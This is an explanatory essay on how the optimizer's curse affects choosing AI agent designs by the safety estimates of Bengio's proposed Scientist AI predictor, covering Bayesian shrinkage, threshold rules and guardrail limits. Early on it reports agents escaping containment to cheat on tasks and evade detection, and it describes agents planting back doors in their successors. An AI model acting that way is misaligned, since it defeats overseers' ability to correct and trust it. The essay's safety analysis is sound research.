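# The optimizer's curse in choosing AI agent designs by a predictor's safety estimates

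## What does it mean to search for a safe agent design with a predictor?

The optimizer's curse is a statistical effect in which the option with the highest estimated value, chosen from many, is on average worse than its estimate. This matters for one proposed way of making safe artificial intelligence. Researchers would first build an AI system that answers questions and has no goals of its own. They would then describe to it many designs for an AI system that does pursue goals, ask how safe each would be, and build the one with the highest safety estimate.

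An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. *The Scientist AI*, an overview for non-specialists by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, breaks agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. A weighing scale has almost no affordances because it can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. The overview counts a system as goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess engine meets this test because it favours winning over losing. A classifier that learns only to fit its data has no such preference, although it would if its designers gave one class double weight.

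A non-agentic predictor is intelligent but has no goals and few ways to act on the world. It takes a question and returns a probability. It is comparable to a climate model, whose forecast stays the same even if people might respond to it foolishly.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, leads the main effort to build such a predictor for general use. He launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 for this purpose, with $40 million from philanthropic backers according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. His case for building the predictor first begins with how companies now make agents. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026 that a language model picks up human drives, including self-preservation, as it learns to imitate human text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, then adds goals that nobody chose. Bengio's September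 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to evade detection.

Such behaviour would do the most damage if the task were to design another AI. An agent with hidden aims could write a back door into its successor, in code too complicated for people to read in full. According to Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, Bengio's most urgent request is that companies not use untrusted AI systems to design the next generation. A predictor without aims would have no reason to sabotage the work.

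Wiblin also reports that critics think the approach would be less solid in practice than on paper and may arrive too late to matter. Bengio concedes that the companies' current method of patching each misbehaviour as it appears is not certain to fail. But he argues that even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is unacceptable and justifies trying something else in parallel.

### The Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) set out the plan, under the name Scientist AI, four months before LawZero's launch. The system has two components. One is a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available data and assigns a probability to each instead of settling on one. These probabilities, called the posterior, follow Bayes' rule. Each is proportional to the theory's prior probability multiplied by the probability of the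 observed data under that theory. The prior favours short theories so steeply that ten extra bits of description cut a theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024.

The other component, the inference machine, takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X. It does so by averaging over the theories:

P(Y | X, data) = sum over theories of P(Y | X, theory) × P(theory | data)

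Suppose the question is whether an agent built to a certain design would cause serious harm in its first year, and three theories about such agents remain plausible given the data. One with weight 0.7 puts the chance at 1 per cent, another with weight 0.2 puts it at 5 per cent, and the third, with weight 0.1, puts it at 40 per cent. The weighted average is 0.007 + 0.010 + 0.040, or 5.7 per cent, and most of it comes from the theory with the least weight. Bengio and his co-authors want the predictor to average over theories in this way, because a system that used only the leading theory would have given an estimate of 1 per cent.

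No computer can carry out this sum over every theory that might describe the world, so a neural network has to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with computing power, but they acknowledge that it can fail. Training can miss a good theory altogether, just as a person with only an altimeter could miss a mountain range they never walked across. It can also find roughly the right theory but get the details wrong. The later paper on the predictor argues that its answers approach the ideal posterior given enough computation, and includes a theorem, under stated assumptions, on how rarely training would produce a dangerous predictor.

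The 2025 proposal names three uses for the system. Scientists could use it to speed up research. Companies could use it as a guardrail that estimates whether an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. AI researchers could use it to help build smarter systems more safely, including superintelligent agents. Bengio repeats this third use in *Introducing LawZero* as something he wants to explore.

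### From answering questions to choosing designs

Bengio and colleagues (2025) say little about how the predictor would help with design. They hope it would help human researchers determine whether anyone can design an assuredly safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how. They say such an agent may be necessary for defence against a rogue one, and they propose asking a predictor because people could trust its answers. They describe no search algorithm and do not specify where the designs would come from, how many to examine or how to choose among them.

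Yet any team that asks "how" will ask about more than one design, and something has to supply the designs. A generator like the one in the LawZero overview could do this. It proposes hypotheses and arguments, and a neutral estimator assigns them probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues hold the generator to a lower safety standard because, they argue, a misleading proposal does no harm if the estimator can evaluate it neutrally. That is reasonable for a single argument. But if the generator proposed thousands of agent designs, neutrality would not be enough, because a neutral estimator can still make mistakes, and a single mistake could put the wrong design at the top of the list and decide what people build.

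The 2025 paper is more concrete about agents already in training. The predictor would evaluate such an agent's policy (the rule that maps its observations to actions), suggest safer modifications, generate stress tests and flag dangerous edge cases. This becomes a search as soon as developers act on the results, even if nobody planned one. If they score twenty modifications in each of fifty rounds, keeping the best each time, they will have scored 1,000 designs.

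In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) surround the predictor with a scaffold, which is ordinary, auditable code that decides which outputs to release. They allow the scaffold to choose among candidate outputs by explicit criteria, including a lower predicted probability of harm. They apply this to forecasts that can influence the events they describe. For example, if voters would elect whichever politician a trusted system named, several forecasts would be self-consistent, and the scaffold could release the one predicted to be safest. Choosing among two or three candidates involves little selection, but applying the same rule to ten thousand agent designs would be a large search. The paper does not cover that case and leaves the safety of agents built around the predictor to future work.

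In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio went further and said that one can ask an honest predictor for the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and that these answers are enough to produce a policy. Wiblin asked whether this meant choosing actions to raise that probability. Bengio agreed, but warned that the policy must not over-optimise against a guardrail that will always make some mistakes. This search takes place inside the agent. An agent that compares 50 possible actions at each of 100 steps relies on 5,000 scores to complete one task. The 2025 paper similarly cautions that drawing high-probability plans from the system might mimic the reward maximisation that the paper set out to avoid.

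### Scores, errors and the size of the search

The same few quantities describe all these cases. A candidate design is a full description of an agent that someone could build: its architecture, training, objective and safeguards. Its safety score is the predictor's estimate of how safe the agent would be, with higher meaning safer. One convenient scale is the probability that no serious harm follows within a given period, and on that scale the design in the example above scores 0.943. True safety is how safe the design would in fact be if people built it and used it. The error is the gap between the two:

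error = safety score − true safety

If the true safety of that design is 0.90, the error is +0.043, where a positive error means the predictor overestimated the design's safety. The search size, N, is the number of candidate designs the predictor scores before anyone chooses one.

When developers choose a design, they have only the predictor's score to go on. They can learn something about the agent's true safety by building it and watching it, but if the harm is irreversible, they learn it too late. A predictor can make errors even without hidden motives. The network may fall short of the ideal posterior, and the ideal posterior may itself be wrong about the world because the data are limited. Bengio and colleagues state their 2026 safety result relative to that posterior, and treat whether the data are rich enough to reveal the relevant hazards as a separate question. Someone also has to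 tell the predictor what counts as serious harm, and any gap between that description and what people care about becomes part of the error. Bengio and colleagues remark that a description able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably be enough to solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

### Taking the best or taking any that pass

Developers can build the candidate with the highest score, or they can set a threshold and accept any candidate that scores above it.

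The guardrails in both papers are threshold rules. In the 2025 version, the predictor estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible reading of the safety rules, and the guardrail rejects the action if that probability is too high. The 2026 version measures how much releasing an output, rather than withholding it, would change the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of harm. If release would raise p from 1 to 2 per cent, the log-odds rise by about 0.70, and the guardrail withholds the output if its limit is at or below that increase. Bengio thinks society should choose the limit, and it may tolerate more risk for some kinds of harm than for others.

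With a fixed threshold, whether a design passes does not depend on which other designs the developers have scored, and if none passes they build nothing. Ranking always selects a design, even when every design in the batch is dangerous, and the top score tends to rise as the batch grows. Suppose one design in a hundred passes the threshold. Developers who stop at the first pass will score about a hundred designs on average and build a typical passing design. Developers who score 10,000 and take the best will find about a hundred passing designs and build the one with the highest score.

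In practice, the rules are hard to separate. A team whose design fails will probably revise and resubmit it, so the threshold filters a long series of attempts. A threshold that only one design in a million can pass selects very strongly, even though nobody ranks the designs. Developers may also combine the rules by discarding every design below the threshold and building the best of the rest. The 2026 scaffold permits this combination for outputs, and it is the natural choice for designs, since few teams would knowingly pass over the safest design on their list.

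A predictor can be honest, have no goals and be nearly right about most designs, yet still rate some too high and others too low. Nobody can tell from the scores alone which are which. Developers who build the design with the highest score favour designs that really are safe, but they also favour designs whose safety the predictor overestimates, because overestimation raises a design's score too. The more designs they search, the more likely they are to pick one with an unusually large overestimate. Before they build anything, they need to know how much the highest score is likely to overstate that design's safety, and whether searching more designs would find a safer agent or only a more overrated one.

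## Why is the design that scores safest usually less safe than its score?

Suppose a predictor's safety estimates are unbiased. This means that if developers choose a design before seeing any scores, the predictor may rate it too high or too low, but the error averages zero across the different ways the predictor's data and training could have turned out. The average is taken across these possibilities because a trained predictor tends to repeat its error each time it scores the same design.

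Developers do not name the top-scoring design in advance, however. They pick it for its score, so its error tends to be positive.

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that this happens whenever people estimate the value of several options and take the highest estimate at face value. They were writing about decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of each of a firm's options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They suggested that the resulting disappointments may be one reason decision makers distrust such recommendations.

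The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out in two inequalities. Let W be the design with the highest score and B the design that is truly safest. Developers know which design is W but not which is B. Then

score(W) − safety(W) ≥ score(W) − safety(B) ≥ score(B) − safety(B)

The first inequality holds because no design is safer than B, and the second because no design scores higher than W. The last expression is the error on B, which averages zero because which design is truly safest does not depend on the predictor. The error on W must therefore average zero or more, so the expected top score is at least the expected true safety of the chosen design. The two are equal only if B is certain to get the top score. The middle expression gives a stronger result: on average, the top score is at least the true safety of B, the safest design in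 the batch.

The proof does not require the errors to have a distribution of a particular shape, to be independent, or to be the same size for every design. It does not give the size of the overestimate. For example, suppose two designs are equally safe and each score is either 1 too high or 1 too low, independently and with equal chances. Both scores are too low a quarter of the time. Otherwise at least one is too high, and developers pick a design whose score is too high. The chosen design's score is therefore too high by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average, although the error on each design averages zero.

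In Smith and Winkler's first example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, three options have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed. The highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations above their true value.

### The winner's curse

Oil companies ran into a version of this problem decades earlier. In 1971 three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, tried to explain why drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico had paid so badly. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) retells their argument. A tract of seabed is worth about the same to every bidder, but each company has to rely on its own experts' estimate of the oil in it. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the highest estimate tends to win. The engineers said a company that wins a tract against 50 rivals should feel ill, because the winner then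 loses money or, if it bid cautiously, makes less than it expected.

The lease records are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Thaler cites an analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969, of which 62 per cent were dry and only 22 per cent were profitable. Another team, using different assumptions about prices and interest, found that the companies made money overall but that 12 of 18 bidders would have made more by bidding less.

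A classroom experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson gives cleaner evidence, because the experimenters knew the true value. They auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8, to business students. The students' estimates were too low, averaging $5.13, yet the winners overpaid, bidding $10.01 on average. Similarly, a predictor that somewhat underestimates the safety of designs on average can still overestimate the safety of the one it ranks first.

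In 1984 Harrison and March wrote about the gap between outcome and estimate in decisions generally. They called it "postdecision surprise", a term Smith and Winkler adopted. Rival companies in an auction make separate estimates of one tract, whereas a single predictor scores all the agent designs in a search, so its errors are more likely than theirs to have common causes.

### How the overestimate grows with the search

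If all N designs are equally safe and the predictor's errors are independent and normal, the expected overestimate is the expected maximum of N draws from the error distribution. The table gives it in standard deviations of the error.

| Designs scored (N) | Expected highest draw | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

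The last column gives a common rule of thumb for the highest of N normal draws, √(2 ln N). The chance that a draw exceeds a high value x shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2), and the highest of N draws should lie near the value that one draw in N exceeds. Setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/N and solving for x gives the rule. Its values are too high by 40 per cent at ten designs and 8 per cent at a million. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a much closer formula, (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴, which agrees with the values in the table to within about 0.01.

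The expected maximum error grows slowly with the number of designs. Going from 1,000 designs to a million adds only 1.6 standard deviations. This assumes that errors are normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. If errors have heavier tails, the growth can be quite different.

### A search through 1,000 designs

Real designs differ in how safe they are. Suppose that true safety is normally distributed across designs, with a mean of 0 (the safety of the average design) and a standard deviation of 1, and that the predictor's errors have the same distribution and are independent of true safety. A design's score is its true safety plus the error. Because the variances add, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

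If developers score 1,000 designs, the highest score will average 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Safety and error contribute to the score in the same way, so each is expected to account for half of it. The chosen design therefore has an expected true safety of about 2.3 and an expected error of about 2.3.

Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, works through the same arithmetic with 2,000 imaginary medical trials and points out that the halving applies to every result, whether or not anyone selects it. If a trial shows a benefit of 4, readers should expect a benefit of 2. Searching makes the halving matter more because it leads developers to the highest scores, which halving reduces the most.

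The top score varies from one search to another. According to Max Grossmann's calculation, the highest of 1,000 standard normal draws lies between 2.68 and 4.05 in 95 per cent of cases, which puts the top score here between about 3.8 and 5.7. The top score is almost never lower than the design's true safety. For that to happen, the error would have to be negative, so safety minus error would have to exceed safety plus error. In this example those two quantities are independent and have the same distribution, so safety minus error would have to exceed the highest of 1,000 other draws from that distribution. The chance of that is 1 in 1,001.

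If these units are log-odds of avoiding serious harm, and the average design has a 10 per cent chance of causing it, then a design with a true safety of 2.3 has a chance of about 1.1 per cent, roughly a ninth of the average. Developers who took its score of 4.6 at face value would believe the chance was about 0.11 per cent, roughly a tenth of the true figure.

The search still helped a lot. A design picked at random has an expected true safety of 0, while the chosen one is, on average, safer than about 99 per cent of designs. The chance that it is less safe than the average design is also 1 in 1,001, by the same argument as before. A perfect predictor would have found a design with a true safety of 3.24. This predictor achieves about 70 per cent of that gain, even though its errors are as large as the real differences between designs. In this example, no other way of choosing from the same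 scores would do better on average. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the general point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that a naive estimate of what the optimizer's decisions are worth will be too high, even though the decisions themselves are not bad.

That helps little if the decision is whether to build anything at all. Developers who would accept a 0.2 per cent risk but not a 1 per cent risk would wrongly go ahead because of the score. Halving every score, which is in effect the Bayesian correction here, would prevent this mistake, provided they knew how large the errors were.

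### Larger errors and real differences

The next table keeps the 1,000 designs and changes only the standard deviation of the errors.

| Standard deviation of errors | Average top score | Average true safety of chosen design | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

As the predictor gets worse, the top score rises and the chosen design gets less safe. A team that compared two predictors by the top score each produced would therefore prefer the worse one. If the predictor's errors have standard deviation k and true safety has standard deviation 1, developers should expect a design's true safety to be 1/(1 + k²) of its score. At k = 3 that is a tenth, the figure Neyman gives for his noisier trials.

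The gap between score and safety is worse when the predictor is accurate about some designs and not about others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal (2026) simulated a choice among 30 charities, half of them well studied and half speculative. The two halves were equally good on average, but the errors in the estimates for the speculative half were four times as large. A speculative charity ranked first 93 per cent of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative half saved nearly twice as many lives. A predictor will probably have the least information about agent designs unlike any yet built, and if its errors on those designs are larger, those designs will fill the top of its ranking in the same way.

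Real differences between designs reduce the expected disappointment. If one design is far better than the rest, errors rarely stop it from scoring highest, and its own error averages zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) simulated three options whose true values were evenly spaced and whose errors had a standard deviation of 1. With gaps of 1, 2 and 3 between neighbouring options, the expected disappointment is 0.54, 0.21 and 0.07, and the chance of picking the best option is 73, 92 and 98 per cent. The 2006 paper gave the right chances, but a mistake in the simulation led it to report disappointments of 0.22, 0.05 and zero, which made the reduction look too strong. Smith and Winkler published a *Correction* in 2007, but Ben-Haim's 2019 notes reprint the old figures.

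The correction matters because a gap between options as large as the typical error removes only about a third of the overestimate, whereas going by the original figures, even modest differences would nearly remove it. The reduction is similar in the larger search of 1,000 designs. When the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the expected overestimate is 3.24 if all the designs are equally safe, 2.29 if their true safety has a standard deviation of 1, and 1.03 if that standard deviation is 3.

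This suggests the curse could get stronger as a design project matures. Early on, developers compare very different designs, some plainly dangerous. Later they compare revisions of one promising design, which differ less in their actual safety. Unless the predictor's errors shrink too, a larger share of each apparent improvement will be error.

### Errors that designs share

The errors that affect ranking may well shrink when the candidates are revisions of one design. Two revisions share most of their features, so the predictor will probably make similar errors about both. Smith and Winkler give the example of an oil field where every development plan relies on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, all the plans look too good, but their order may still be right.

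In the example of the two equally safe designs, suppose the errors always match. Both scores are then 1 too high half the time and 1 too low half the time, so the error on the chosen design averages zero instead of +0.5. If the errors are always opposite, one of the two designs scores 1 too high each time, developers always pick that design, and the average error is +1.

In the search through 1,000 designs, suppose half the variance of the errors comes from a mistake that raises or lowers every score by the same amount. That mistake cannot change which design wins, so only the other half of the variance affects the choice. The expected overestimate drops from 2.29 to 1.32, and the expected true safety of the chosen design rises from 2.29 to 2.65.

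The shared error remains, however. It averages zero over all the predictors that developers might have trained, but they have trained only one. If that predictor relies on a wrong theory of how training shapes an agent's goals, it may overrate every design in the batch by a similar amount, and comparing the scores won't reveal this. When errors are shared, developers choose better among the designs, but the score is no safer to rely on when they decide whether to build.

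### Accepting any design that passes

Accepting designs that score above a fixed threshold, instead of ranking them, does not prevent overestimation. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes a systematic overvaluation of any uncertain prospect that people choose because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. (To satisfice is to accept an option that is good enough.) Marks regards this as the most general of the three curses. It can occur without rival bidders or a list of options to rank, so it can affect a single design that developers submit once.

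In the earlier example, where safety and error both have a standard deviation of 1, one design in a hundred passes a threshold of 3.29. Designs that pass have an average score of 3.77 and an average true safety of 1.88. These averages don't depend on how many designs the developers score before one passes, as long as they stop there. If they instead score 10,000 designs and take the best, its score will average about 5.4 and its true safety about 2.7. The top-ranked design is safer on average than one chosen by the threshold, but its score also overstates its safety by more.

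Developers can allow for this by requiring a score higher than the safety they need. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, reached a similar rule for companies weighing new ideas. If a random innovation would be worse than the status quo and valuations are noisy, managers should reject anything that does not look substantially better than what they have. In the example, developers who want an expected true safety of at least 2 from any design they accept must require a score of at least 4, which only about one design in 430 will reach.

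How likely a passing design is to be safe also depends on how common safe designs are to begin with. Suppose for simplicity that every design is either safe or dangerous, and that the threshold passes 90 per cent of safe designs and 1 per cent of dangerous ones. The table shows what happens to 10,000 designs.

| Share of designs that are safe | Safe designs that pass | Dangerous designs that pass | Share of passes that are dangerous |
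|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 1% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 92% |

The predictor is equally accurate in every row. When half the designs are safe, a pass is strong evidence of safety, but when one in a thousand is safe, most designs that pass are dangerous. If none were safe, one in a hundred would still pass, and a team that kept submitting new designs until one passed would need about a hundred attempts on average.

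## Would a perfectly honest Bayesian predictor escape the curse?

Halving every score corrected the overestimate in the search through 1,000 designs, but the developers had to know how large the predictor's errors were and do the halving themselves. An ideal Bayesian predictor's scores would already include the correction. Each score would be the design's expected true safety, given everything the predictor had learned. On average, the chosen design's score would match its true safety, no matter how many designs the developers searched.

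### Why the ideal score survives selection

Write I for the predictor's information and define

score(i) = E[safety(i) | I]

as the expected true safety of design i given I. Developers look at the scores and choose a design W. Because I determines every score, it also determines which design is W. Given I, then, W is one particular design, and its expected safety is its score:

E[safety(W) | I] = score(W)

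Averaging over everything the predictor might have learned gives

E[safety(W)] = E[score(W)]

so the error on the chosen design averages zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) sets out this proof in four lines. It is the basis of the remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed for the curse, which they called "disciplined skepticism".

The proof does not depend on the search size or the rule for choosing. Developers could take the highest score, accept the first design above a threshold, or keep searching until they saw a score they liked. In the earlier threshold example, they had to require a raw score of 4 to be sure of an expected true safety of 2, but with ideal scores they could require a score of 2.

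This is consistent with the proof that the top score is too high on average, because that proof assumed scores that are unbiased whatever a design's true safety is, and Bayesian scores are not. In the main example, a design with a true safety of 3 gets a raw score of 3 on average but a Bayesian score of only 1.5. The ideal predictor underrates the safest designs and overrates the most dangerous ones, so its error on the truly safest design is negative on average, while the proof needed that error to average zero. Smith and Winkler called the issue one of "proper conditioning", in a passage that a reader quotes below the blog post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. People know the estimates but not the true values when they choose, so they need estimates that are right on average given what they know.

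### Shrinkage in the main example

The correction uses shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the average of its group and pulls noisier estimates more strongly. In the search through 1,000 designs, shrinkage halves the average top score from 4.58 to 2.29, equal to the average true safety of the chosen design.

An individual design can still be less safe than its Bayesian score. If the score is 2.29, the design's true safety has a standard deviation of 0.71 around that figure. It is as likely to be below the score as above it, and has a one-in-forty chance of being below 0.9.

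The result also depends on the predictor estimating the right quantity. On the log-odds scale used earlier, a true safety of exactly 2.29 means a 1.1 per cent chance of serious harm. But the true safety is uncertain, and the less safe possibilities raise the risk more than the safer ones lower it, so the ideal predictor puts the chance of serious harm at about 1.4 per cent. Developers who care about that probability should have the predictor estimate it directly instead of converting an average from another scale.

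When some scores are noisier than others, shrinkage can change the ranking. A familiar kind of design's raw score of 2, with an error standard deviation of 0.5, shrinks to 1.6. A novel design's raw score of 4, with an error standard deviation of 2, shrinks to 0.8, so the novel design drops from first place to second.

Choosing by Bayesian scores therefore improves the decision as well as the estimate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that this method never does worse on average than choosing by raw scores. A design's expected safety is its Bayesian score, so no design has higher expected safety than the one with the top Bayesian score.

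### Using everything that went into the choice

Many people find it odd that selection should make no difference. Senn (2017), in *Thinking Statistically*, gives the example of a clinical programme comparing several treatments. Under a standard prior, the Bayesian estimate for a treatment is the same whether someone picked it at random or because it had the best results. Senn attributes this paradox to the statistician Dawid.

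The result holds only if the score accounts for everything that influenced the choice. Suppose developers reword one design's description 100 times, get a raw score with an independent error each time, and keep only the highest. For a design of average safety, that score will be about 2.51. Halving it gives 1.25, although the design's true safety is 0. Halving treats the highest score as the only one, whereas a predictor that used all 100 scores would get very close to the truth.

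Searching through 100 separate designs is different, because each new score then comes with a new true safety. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) makes a related point about medical trials in which researchers look at the data partway through. It argues that the usual view, that the early look affects classical estimates but not Bayesian ones, depends heavily on which universe of trials one averages over, and it derives a Bayesian estimate that corrects for the early look. Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, also examines an alternative to the conventional view, for data that analysts see only if the values fall within a known set.

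The predictor therefore needs the history of the search. If developers search longer when safe designs are scarce, the length of the search is evidence about the designs. A predictor that receives only the final candidate cannot use that evidence, so its score is no longer the expected safety given all the information that influenced the choice.

### A wrong prior over designs

Even with the full history, the predictor needs an accurate estimate of how much designs differ in true safety. The next table uses the same 1,000 designs and errors but varies the standard deviation of true safety that the predictor's prior assumes.

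| Standard deviation of true safety in the prior | Share of raw score kept | Average top score | Average true safety of chosen design | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.92 | 2.29 | −1.38 |
| 1 (correct) | 50% | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 3.67 | 2.29 | +1.38 |
| 3 | 90% | 4.13 | 2.29 | +1.83 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 4.58 | 2.29 | +2.29 |

The developers pick the same design in every row, and only its score changes. A very broad prior barely shrinks the scores, so it brings back nearly all of the curse, even though it may look like a modest way to express ignorance. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points this out and adds that people's priors will generally be broader than the true distribution, which leaves some of the overestimate in place.

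In *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, Senn (2008) recasts the paradox with a hierarchical prior, which treats the features of the group as unknown too. He finds that the conclusions depend disturbingly on how the analyst specifies the prior. With such a prior, the other designs' scores help show what a typical design is like. Senn says in a 2013 guest post, *Dawid’s Selection Paradox*, that this can partly restore the intuition that selection matters.

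But the predictor cannot tell from the scores alone how much to shrink them. In the example, the scores have a variance of 2, half of it from real differences and half from error. If real differences contributed only 0.2 and error contributed 1.8, the scores would look the same, yet the right estimate would be a tenth of the raw score instead of half. To tell the two cases apart, the predictor needs evidence from outside the batch about how large its errors are, such as records of agents that people have built and watched.

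Bengio and colleagues favour a prior that gives shorter theories more weight. This prior implies some spread of safety across agent designs, but favouring short theories doesn't guarantee that the spread is right. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay on choosing what to fund, argues that Bayesian remedies for the curse are often unrealistic when uncertainty is large and poorly understood. That objection is stronger for unbuilt agents than for familiar charities. It is a reason to distrust the size of the correction, but not to omit it.

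### Data that never revealed the hazard

The proof averages over all the worlds that the prior allows, but developers build the agent in only one of them. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* illustrates the difference with a die. Alice thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the die is loaded, in which case it lands on 5 one time in five instead of one time in six. She rolls it once. If the die is loaded, there is an 80 per cent chance that she will roll something other than a 5 and be misled, because her probability that it is loaded will fall to 9.6 per cent even though she updates correctly. Averaged over the possible rolls of a loaded die, her probability rises very slightly, to 10.06 per cent.

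More rolls would correct Alice's mistake. Developers may be unable to get corrective data like this if a hazard appears only in agents more capable than any yet built. Bengio and colleagues assume that the mechanisms behind future events are the same as those behind some past events. That is reasonable for the laws of physics, but a mechanism may leave no trace in the data if nobody has yet built an agent that would trigger it.

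Suppose one theory includes such a hazard and takes ten more bits to describe than a theory without it. Its prior probability is then about a thousandth of the other theory's, and that ratio stays the same if the data never distinguish the two. Design A has a 0.3 per cent chance of causing serious harm under either theory. Design B has a 0.1 per cent chance if the hazard is absent and is certain to cause serious harm if it is real. The ideal predictor estimates a 0.3 per cent chance of harm for A and 0.2 per cent for B, so the developers choose B, even though it will cause serious harm if the hazard is real.

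Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, describes this weakness in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). Under Goodhart's law, a measure that tracked a goal stops tracking it once people optimize the measure. Demski had earlier claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats the form of Goodhart's law that comes from selecting on noise, but withdrew the claim in this essay. Demski argues that averaging over many theories encourages hedging only weakly, because a moderate gain under most theories can outweigh a terrible result under one. Calling the averaged choice optimal assumes that the prior is objectively correct, or at least that one of its theories is true.

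A defender can reply that B is the better bet if a thousandth is the right weight for the hazard. Developers should then choose B and expect to lose such a bet about once in a thousand times. Bayesian immunity guarantees no more than that, which is little reassurance if the loss is irreversible or if the weight merely reflects how many bits it took to describe a danger that nobody had studied.

### A network that only approximates the posterior

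A trained predictor will only approximate the ideal posterior. Bengio and colleagues call the network's answer Q and the ideal answer P. They argue that, for a query drawn from those the system receives in use, Q is within δ of P with probability above 1 − β, and that β approaches zero as computing power increases.

If the margin δ held for every design in a search, the chosen design's score could exceed its ideal score by at most δ, and its ideal score could fall short of the best available by at most 2δ. The damage would be small only if δ were small compared with the risk at stake. A margin of 0.1 percentage points is harmless when the risk is 10 per cent but not when it is 0.1 per cent.

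The promise allows exceptions, however, and sets no limit on how wrong they can be. Suppose β is one in a million. A design picked at random would then be an exception at most once in a million times, but developers who score ten million designs drawn like the queries that the promise covers should expect up to about ten exceptions. The search favours the exceptions that the network overrates. If one exception in ten gets a nearly perfect score, there is about a 63 per cent chance that the batch contains at least one such design, which would probably be chosen.

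Bengio and colleagues do not make this calculation; it is an inference from their bound. The bound is even weaker for the winning design, which matters most but accounts for only one of the ten million queries. The network could be badly wrong about the winner of every such search and still meet the guarantee, because those errors would make up one in ten million of its answers and the guarantee allows one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is about the distribution of queries and that a network with finite training may be overconfident on rare ones. They compare rare queries to the new experiments that overturn well-established theories, and suggest wide confidence intervals where safety is critical.

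Its theorem about dangerous predictors does not fill the gap, because it concerns harms that require many coordinated mistakes or very large ones. In one illustration, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If the predictor had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving each turn, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of its approving all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Choosing an agent design is different because one mistaken score can be enough. The search itself finds the design with that score and selects it, so the predictor does not have to coordinate its mistakes.

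The paper excludes harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also leaves out corrections for finite data and computation, and adversarial queries, which are written to mislead the predictor. These exclusions make sense in a paper about whether a predictor will develop hidden goals, but they cover most of what could go wrong when an honest predictor ranks millions of designs.

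In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio argues that the network's most dangerous approximation error is to miss a plausible theory altogether. Including a false theory of harm would mostly make the predictor too cautious, whereas missing a true one can make it confidently wrong. In the earlier example, three theories gave a design a 5.7 per cent chance of causing harm. Without the most pessimistic theory, the estimate would fall to 1.9 per cent. Drawing more theories from the same network would not reveal the omission, because the network hardly ever produces the missing theory. Bengio suggests exploring more widely and ensuring that the network covers every theory humans have written down, so that it would miss only theories that humans also miss.

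### Calibration among the top scores

Developers might instead check the predictor's record. A predictor is calibrated if a fraction p of the claims it gives probability p turn out to be true. But a predictor can be very well calibrated overall and still be badly calibrated on the designs it ranks highest.

Suppose the predictor scores a million designs and is perfectly calibrated on 999,000 of them. It gives each of the other 1,000 its highest score, a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe, but only 900 of them are safe. Averaged over all the designs, the miscalibration is about a hundredth of a percentage point, which no ordinary test would detect. But developers who always build a top-scoring design face a 10 per cent risk of harm when they expect 0.1 per cent.

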